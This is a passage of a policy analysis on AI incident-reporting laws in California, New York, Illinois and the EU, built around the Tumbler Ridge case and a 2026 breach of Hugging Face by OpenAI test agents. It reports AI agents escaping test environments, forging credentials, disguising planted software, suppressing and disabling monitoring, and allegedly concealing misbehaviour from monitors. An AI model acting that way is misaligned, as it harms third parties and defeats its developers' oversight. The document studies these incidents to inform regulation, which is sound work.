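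How OpenAI reached that decision is disputed. In September 2026, students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed 30 complaints against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team had any part in the original decision, and denied that political or public relations factors played a role. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon did not address what the investigators recommended. Altman has apologised to the town for the failure to alert police.

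By OpenAI's own account, a requirement that the danger be imminent helped keep the case from the police. SB 53 also uses the word "imminent". That standard suits an attack on a water plant but works badly for a person who may spend months deciding whether to act. Many people write about violence and never commit any, so it would be unfair to judge the reviewers entirely by what happened later. But a less demanding test would have let the police share in the judgement, and they could have checked what else they knew about the person.

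OpenAI has since relaxed its test for referrals. O'Leary wrote that a referral no longer depends on the user having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria. O'Leary also promised better detection of banned users who return. Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) that in March the minister asked OpenAI to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP.

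OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They pass the more serious cases to investigators, who assess the risk against structured criteria and get help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for earlier quarters, so it is hard to tell how much difference the new criteria have made. It plans to publish its first safety report with such data in early 2027.

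Outsiders have struggled to examine the original decision. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). The next month, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

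Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the legal scholar Michael Geist (2026) instead calls for openness about how companies handle such cases, and treats the issue as one of balancing safety against privacy. Canada's Bill C-34 would similarly require operators of digital services to describe any protocols they have for alerting police to serious risks and disclose how often they do so, according to *Bill C-34*, a guide by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

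Privacy is a good reason for caution about reporting what users write, because a low threshold would send many innocent people's conversations to the police. It is a much weaker reason to delay reporting a danger from a developer's own agent, because the developer can usually describe what the agent is doing, such as tampering with a water plant, without revealing anyone's private conversations.

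### Whether the law should name a recipient

There are good reasons to let the developer choose whom to warn. A contaminated water supply, a new pathogen and a planned shooting call for different responders, who may be in another state or country. A fixed recipient would have to relay most warnings, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. If OpenAI had decided to act on the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, a rule that sent every warning to Cal OES first would have made the RCMP wait for a California agency to pass the warning on.

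But the freedom to choose helps only if the developer knows whom to call. Even OpenAI, which had staff to review violent users, was still promising in February 2026 to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. A smaller developer without such staff would probably do worse. And a team used to reporting threats of violence may not have an after-hours number for any water utility.

California could keep the flexible rule and add a fixed recipient. A developer would call whichever responder seemed most suitable, then immediately call the State Warning Center, which could correct a bad choice and alert anyone the developer had missed. Cal OES would get some unnecessary calls about distant events, but that seems a minor drawback. The rule would also need to apply whenever people are in danger, even if no one has been hurt yet. Developers could do most of this without waiting for the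 Legislature. They could draw up a list of emergency contacts now and call the numbers at night to check that someone answers.

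## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026: who was told, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it did not intend to release, when agents running on them left the test environment and reached the public internet. SB 53 had been in force for six months. Several public bodies looked into the breach, but only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack.

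### From the first warnings to the public announcement

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service, and takes the service offline |
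| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice about the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
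| July 21 | OpenAI announces the incident publicly |

KQED reported that Hugging Face found the intrusion and shut it down on its own. In its notice, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and OpenAI said they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets.

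OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. The alert two days later concerned agents that were gaining control of OpenAI's systems, and at first OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face. Then its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said it had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation.

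Accounts differ on who alerted whom. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI gives more credit to its own alert of July 19. The two accounts are probably compatible. OpenAI's monitoring detected agents misbehaving on its own systems, but the company needed Hugging Face's evidence to be reasonably sure that they had also attacked another company. In either case, Hugging Face knew about the attack days before OpenAI did.

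The earlier warnings offered a better chance to prevent harm. By July 5, OpenAI knew that agents in a hacking test had taken control of one of its internal services. It fixed the weaknesses it had found, reported a flaw in the software to its maker, JFrog, and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise how closely the agents were working together. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It ran the automated review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

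SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to tell anyone about the events of June 27 or July 5, since nobody was hurt. A voluntary report might not have changed much, because Cal OES could not have ordered the company to keep the tests switched off. But if an outsider had asked why agents had been able to take over a service meant to help contain them, OpenAI might have been slower to restart the tests.

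### Which public bodies heard about it

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the statement as relayed by KQED named no agency. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions its executives, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two AI research groups and the affected companies, but no public body.

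The police could have done little to limit this attack. Any police force that Hugging Face alerted before July 20 would have been looking for an unknown intruder, and by the time OpenAI identified the intruder, it was already stopping the tests. Police could still have preserved evidence and looked for the few other victims. The agents had used an account at another hosting company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and had broken into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

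A well-informed recipient might have helped most between July 16 and July 20, when each company had half the evidence. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI knew that agents in its hacking tests had recently taken over an internal service. Someone with both reports might have connected them several days sooner, which would have mattered because OpenAI's agents were still breaking into more of the company's own systems on July 19. No public body routinely received both reports, and SB 53 would not have brought them together, because it puts no duty on the victim of an attack.

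State attorneys general took the most visible action, mostly under consumer protection law. The Iowa Attorney General's Office announced on August 3, in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), that 15 states were demanding an explanation. Their letter also told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In response to news of Alabama's probe, OpenAI promised to share its technical report with relevant authorities and publish its findings.

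Unlike a letter of this kind, a subpoena can compel a company to act. Alabama's attorney general announced one on August 21, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico story. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. His office was therefore engaged early and had stronger powers than Cal OES, which SB 53 names as the recipient of incident reports. Cal OES told legislators in August that the breach fell below the threshold for a report.

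### Whether SB 53 required a report

The breach clearly fell outside most of the definition of a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The 24-hour rule did not apply either, since nobody's life was in danger. Pho (2026) reported the state's conclusion under the headline *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, which makes the law sound more settled than it is.

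The argument for a duty to report relies on the category of incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which does not require an injury. The California Legislature excluded such deception only when it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

That exclusion is a weak reason to say OpenAI had no duty to report. OpenAI's technical report supports Arnold and Llerena's point that the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception. The company describes its agents' actions as unintended and says it had set up controls to keep them isolated. It would be strange to say OpenAI designed a test to elicit behaviour it was trying to prevent. Some of the earlier misbehaviour, in May, took place during training, so an exclusion for evaluations would not cover it.

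A test that Anthropic ran in April fits the exclusion much better. According to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. The exclusion would probably cover any deception in the requested escape, but perhaps not in what the model did afterward.

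In the exclusion, "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer. Someone defending the state's position could read it more broadly, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards to see its models hack at full strength, and breaking out of a test environment is a form of hacking. But if every hacking test were exempt, developers would have no duty to report under this heading in the setting where agents have so far caused the most trouble.

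It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They forged credentials that one of its services accepted as genuine, and they planted their own software under the name of a trusted program. But SB 53 does not specify whether deceiving a developer's software counts as deceiving the developer. The agents were mainly looking for the answers to their test. Passing off stolen answers as their own work would mislead OpenAI about their abilities, but that is different from misleading it to escape its controls.

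It is debatable whether the breach met the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI describes it as the first known case in which a group of automated agents attacked somebody without authorisation, and calls their abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". It also expects hostile groups to build similar teams of agents and use them deliberately. These statements support the view that the company should have reported the breach. However, the damage was modest and a prototype was mainly responsible. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. This finding is more reassuring about ChatGPT than about a stolen model or the next internal test.

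OpenAI seems to have had an arguable duty to report, though the best defence of the state's view is that the agents deceived OpenAI's machines, not its people. A cautious company could have filed anyway. A report on the July breach itself would have added little, because the four items SB 53 requires would have contained almost nothing new. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the report was due on August 4, two weeks after the company had disclosed the breach publicly.

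The threshold matters far more for incidents that a company has not announced. In one possible example, OpenAI said in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Attorney General's complaint as recounted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the case for a report might be stronger than it was in July.

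### What investigators learned that the public had not

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed.

These are allegations, and many of the incidents may have been minor. But if the figures are right, the public knew about at most a third of the cases, even after a major scandal had given OpenAI strong reason to be open. Cal OES cannot demand records, so it had no comparable way of finding the rest.

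The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehaviour and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. If Bonta can prove this about the agents in the July breach, it would strengthen the argument that OpenAI should have reported the breach under SB 53.

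OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The company did publish far more about the breach than any law required, and a suit that relies partly on a company's own disclosures could make the next company disclose less. The gap between 80 and 27 is a reason to think that voluntary openness has limits even without such suits.

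The financial penalties might not be large. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. The most useful remedy for public safety would be a court order to change how the company tests its models, but that depends on Bonta winning the case or reaching a settlement, which may take years.

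Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that by September, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused a different model after it escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In July, KQED listed Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI among the developers that had disclosed no similar incidents, and noted that this did not mean none had occurred. By November, Governor Newsom's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

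### California's plans for faster reports and a power to shut models down

Newsom responded on September 18 with an executive order that gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. The order refers to agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". The recommendations were to cover a wider definition of critical safety incidents and a requirement for a "kill switch" whose effectiveness independent organisations would check continually.

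This was a considerable change of mind for Newsom, who in 2024 had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by Scott Wiener that would have required developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025 that SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they had that ability. After the breach, Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

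The state published its recommendations on November 18 under the title *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Those on incident reporting and emergency shutdown, according to Lost Coast Outpost and the Governor of California, are as follows:

- Developers would report more kinds of AI safety incidents to government agencies.
- The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.
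- Companies would have to develop protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and have those protocols verified.
- Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

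Under these proposals, a 48-hour deadline that started on July 20 would have expired on July 22, a day after OpenAI's public announcement, so the state would have learned nothing new from a faster report of the attack itself. A wider definition could have made a much bigger difference. If it had covered agents that seize control of a developer's internal systems, OpenAI would have had to report its July 5 discovery by July 7, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The details of the new definition may therefore matter more than the deadline.

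The shutdown power would not have helped during the attack, because neither the state nor OpenAI knew the attack was happening, and OpenAI did not refuse to act once it understood the situation. The requirement to demonstrate a shutdown looks more valuable, because a company cannot quickly obey a shutdown order if it cannot quickly find every running copy of the model. OpenAI began containing the incident on July 20, but its staff did not report until three days later that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25, and on July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

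The proposals have drawn considerable support. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, called them "sharp and tightly focused on the most important things", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Anthropic welcomed their attention to independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with legislators on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

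Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that a law can authorise a shutdown without settling what evidence would justify one, who could order it, or whether anyone had tested the procedure. The July breach shows how difficult it is to decide what evidence is enough. On June 27, OpenAI's own responders examined the agents' behaviour and concluded that the test could continue. A state official with less information would have found it even harder to justify an order to stop.

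The harm from a mistaken shutdown would also depend heavily on how widely the model is used. Stopping an unreleased prototype would delay some research, but switching off a model that hospitals, banks and software companies use every day could cause an emergency of its own, and an official who knew this might hesitate for too long. Legislators could reduce the problem by also giving the state milder powers, such as ordering a company to pause a test, cut a model's internet access or disable one feature. An official would probably be more willing to use these powers early, when there is still little evidence.

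Verification would take time to arrange. Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish the procedures for independent verification organisations to apply for recognition. The auditors' independence is also a concern. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. To address this, the state's recommendations suggest that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies.

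Faster and broader reporting could also overwhelm Cal OES. If OpenAI alone lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a definition that covered every such case might bring in hundreds of reports a year from the whole industry, each due within 48 hours. A short first notice would ease the burden on developers, but Cal OES would still need enough skilled staff to spot the rare report that needed a phone call that night.

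Newsom objected that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. The new recommendations partly address this by calling for baseline standards for all AI companies. The shutdown power could also give false security, because an order to a developer cannot stop a stolen model running on someone else's servers.

Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, has urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Whoever drafts the new law will also have to decide what Cal OES must do with a report. If SB 53's rules on this stay the same, the agency could receive a warning within 48 hours and have no duty to pass it to anyone.

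## New York and Illinois: a financial regulator and an emergency agency as recipients

From January 1, 2027, frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York and Illinois. Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS). Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they go to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) and the state's Attorney General. Both laws copy California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

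An earlier version of New York's law, passed in 2025, would have sent reports to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act New Compliance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. It also covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested.

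Legislators replaced that text in March 2026 and delayed the start to 2027. The original would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, so it would have been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI might well have had to report those events to an emergency agency, although it could have disputed whether they pointed to critical harm.

### How the two laws differ from California's

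| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | The new DFS office | IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" | 72 hours from learning facts that support "a reasonable belief" |
| Power to make rules | Only about equivalent federal rules | General, including new reporting requirements | No general power in the Act |
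| Fees | None | Large developers share the costs | Large developers share the costs |
| Where the recipient may send reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | The same list as California |

A "reasonable belief" can arise well before engineers finish investigating, so Illinois's reporting period may start days before a company is sure. New York's starting point is less clear, because the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) joins two starting points with "or" and does not specify which one governs. A court would probably choose the earlier date. A developer could argue for the later one, but a company nearly always has grounds for a belief before it makes a formal determination, so that reading would make the "reasonable belief" wording almost redundant.

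New York's power to make rules could matter more than its deadline. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore make developers state whether the harm is continuing and whom they have already warned, neither of which is among California's four required items. IEMA-OHS could presumably add such questions to its own form, but it would have a weaker legal basis for requiring developers to answer them.

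Both states also require large developers to register and name three people to answer government inquiries. Officials therefore have someone to call, but neither law requires any of the three to be reachable at night or to understand the model. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but do not have to register. Neither law lets the state refuse or withdraw a registration because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

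The fees on large developers should give both recipients steadier funding than they would get from the state budget. Each developer pays a pro rata share of the cost of administering the law, and Illinois also charges for any shortfall from earlier years. Neither law specifies how to calculate the shares. Because only a handful of companies pay, officials might hesitate to offend them, but the companies cannot legally withhold the money.

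New York has the best provisions of the three states for passing reports on. The phrase "other governmental entities" is broad enough to include a county health department or another state's emergency agency. The law's suggested considerations are the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate. Officials "may" also consider trade secrets, whereas those in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" them. The New York office must consider sending each report to the attorney general, but it does not have to send a report to anyone, and the provision does not mention private companies such as utilities.

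A federal reporting rule would also affect New York and Illinois differently. All three state laws let developers meet certain duties by following an equivalent federal standard, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois has no such requirement, so IEMA-OHS could stop receiving reports.

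### What each kind of recipient can do

DFS already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. Wilkinson Barker Knauer's *State Regulatory Developments* describes a letter in which DFS told these firms to consider extra measures against the risks of frontier AI. Accompanying guidance covered repairing software flaws faster, coordinating with suppliers and monitoring more closely. If a model attacked several banks, DFS would know whom to call and could tell other banks what to look for, but for an attack on a water plant it would first have to find an agency that works with such plants.

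The financial regulator's powers over banks don't extend to AI developers. The RAISE Act does not expressly let the new office inspect a developer, demand its logs or order it to stop a test, and the only penalties the office can impose itself concern registration and fees. The office could establish some supervision through regulations, but that would take time, and a developer might challenge rules that went much beyond reporting.

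IEMA-OHS, as an emergency agency, has the opposite strengths. Like Cal OES, it should find it easier to reach police and hospitals than to judge a frontier model's behaviour, and the AI law gives it no power to make a developer contain a model. But it has a source of information that Cal OES lacks, because Illinois protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger directly to IEMA-OHS. The agency might therefore hear from an engineer even when the company has stayed silent.

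The attorneys general of New York and Illinois can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Attorneys general can often demand documents under other laws, as California's did after the July breach. But a lawsuit takes months, and the two AI laws provide only for civil penalties, so an attorney general who wanted a judge to halt a dangerous model immediately would have to rely on some other law.

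Fear of a lawsuit could make developers less candid with an attorney general, but this risk is easy to overstate because having an incident does not in itself violate the Illinois law. The law penalises failures such as not reporting, making misleading statements and breaking published safety commitments. An honest report could still help the state bring a consumer protection case.

On paper, Illinois has the best set of recipients, because one can alert responders and the other can punish a company that reports late. New York could get much of the same benefit by using its rulemaking power to require developers to send copies of their reports to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, the emergency agency that legislators removed from the law.

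### Hiring and portals

New York is further along. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at its office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. That background suits an office that will write rules and pursue registrations, but DIGIT will also need engineers and probably someone who has worked in emergency response.

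DIGIT opened its online portal on November 10, initially for developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The portal requires a login. DFS says the public will be able to report incidents once the law takes effect.

Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026) reports that the state is also planning a centre to test frontier systems independently and train AI safety experts. The centre could eventually supply some of the technical judgement that DIGIT lacks. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Its duties include investigating potential harms and enforcing state AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates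 unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

Illinois has had less time to prepare, since Governor JB Pritzker signed its law only in July. The state does not appear to have announced a reporting portal or any staff for the work. It needs at least a registration form by January 1, less than four weeks away, because from that day no large developer may operate a frontier model in Illinois without a disclosure statement on file.

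### One incident in three states

Suppose that in early 2027 a large California developer loses control of an agent running on its frontier model, and the agent tampers with the refrigeration system at a warehouse in Illinois. Ammonia leaks and injures a worker. Customers in New York use the same model, so the RAISE Act applies too. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, the developer has strong evidence in its logs that its own model was responsible. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, its engineers confirm the cause.

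| Recipient | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| IEMA-OHS | Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois Attorney General | Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. |
| DIGIT in New York | Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m., or Saturday, February 6, 9 a.m., if the clock starts with the developer's determination |
| Cal OES | February 16 if the developer discovered the incident on Monday; February 18 if it did so on Wednesday |

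The developer must therefore file four reports on one injury. If the agent could still hurt someone at another warehouse, the developer must also warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The three states word that duty almost identically, so one call to a suitable authority would probably satisfy them all. IEMA-OHS would be a sensible choice, and a written report to it that day could count towards both the reporting and warning duties.

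None of the three laws requires the recipients to share what they know. The two Illinois offices would each have a copy from the start, but Cal OES could remain unaware for another two weeks. DIGIT could send its report to Cal OES. IEMA-OHS might not be able to, because "appropriate State agencies" in the Illinois law most naturally means agencies of Illinois. Its officials could presumably still phone their counterparts with a warning, which could be valuable if warehouses in other states used the same refrigeration controls.

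In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Access to this platform would be an unexpected benefit of choosing DFS. But Cal OES and IEMA-OHS are not financial regulators, so they would presumably need special access, and the narrower lists in their own laws might prevent them from sending reports back. The platform would also be of little use in an emergency unless someone was monitoring it when a report arrived.

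### A single standard or several recipients

The technology industry's usual objection to state AI laws is that companies should not have to follow several sets of rules for the same risk. *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) makes this case against the RAISE Act, arguing that it adds friction and takes the country further from a clear national approach, even though its goals closely resemble California's. A White House official made a similar complaint to Spangler about a "patchwork of conflicting state laws", and the federal government has been trying to override such laws.

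For incident reports alone, the extra work looks modest. The definitions match and the forms require nearly the same facts, so one document could serve all four recipients. The bigger burdens are probably separate registrations and fees, and the annual independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028. But the reports are due when engineers may still be trying to contain the incident, and each office may have its own questions. The problem would grow if many more states adopted similar requirements, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

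The best reply is that having several recipients guards against one failing to act. An office might be short of staff, misunderstand a report or be busy with a flood. The July breach gives this some support, since attorneys general demanded answers even though Cal OES saw no reportable incident. They could do so because the breach was public. When a company doesn't disclose an incident publicly, a second official with a copy of the report may be the only check on the first. But four offices might each assume that another has taken charge.

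States could address much of the industry's complaint by using a shared form that goes to every recipient at once and agreeing in advance which recipient takes the lead. Supporters of state laws do not necessarily want a separate system in each state. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

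Extra recipients do not help, though, when an incident falls outside the definition the three states share. A theft of model weights, for example, is not covered until someone is injured.

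## The European Union: reports from model developers to the AI Office

In the European Union, a developer may have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt. The AI Act creates the duty to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines. Reports go to the AI Office, which can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market. The US state AI laws don't give that power to any of the bodies that receive reports under them.

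The duty applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

Article 55(1)(c), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures. The report must go "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Article 55 does not set a deadline in days or specify when it is appropriate to tell a national authority. *Recital 115*, part of the Act's preamble and published by the European Commission, omits "as appropriate", which suggests that legislators expected national authorities to hear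 about most incidents. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and creates no duty, so a provider could defend reporting to the AI Office alone.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), as set out in DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), an event or fault involving an AI system is a serious incident if it causes one of these harms, even indirectly:

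- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than the one the three US states share. It covers serious harm to even one person's health, sets no billion-dollar threshold for property damage, and includes incidents to which the model contributed indirectly. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge could qualify if a chatbot's answers had helped the killer prepare, but SB 53 would not cover it.

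Near misses still do not qualify, and a disruption to infrastructure qualifies only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI agent blacked out a city for six hours before engineers restored power, the provider could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible. On that reading, the provider would have to report the blackout only if it had also injured someone or caused one of the other harms.

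Little official guidance explains these terms. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers reports about high-risk AI systems under Article 73 and expressly excludes reports under Article 55. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code of Practice leaves open.

### The Code of Practice deadlines

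Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which the European Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets a reporting deadline for each type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
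| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the incident occurs. Suppose attackers shut down a hospital's computers in Lyon on March 1, and the provider finds on March 20 that they used its model. Its report on the breach is due on March 25. The provider is expected to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It may miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

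The Code allows 10 days to report a death, twice as long as for a cyberattack, which seems odd. Article 73 also allows 10 days for a death. The time needed to establish a cause of death is a weak justification here, because the period begins only once the provider already suspects its model. The Act still requires providers to avoid undue delay, so a provider that understood the cause of a death on the first day and waited until the tenth to report it could arguably break the law while meeting the Code's deadline.

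The five-day category matters most for early warning. Under the Code, weights are exfiltrated when an unauthorised person or the model itself accesses them or transfers them out of secure storage. A developer whose model copies itself to rented servers therefore seems to have five days to report it, even if nobody is hurt. California would probably require a report of the same event only if the model had deceived its developer.

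However, such a breach is not on the Act's list of harms, and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A reluctant signatory could argue that stolen weights are not a serious incident until someone uses them to cause one of the four listed harms. Relying on this argument would be a considerable risk, because the drafters explicitly named theft of weights and the argument would make much of the five-day category pointless. The Commission could settle the question with brief guidance.

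### What the reports contain

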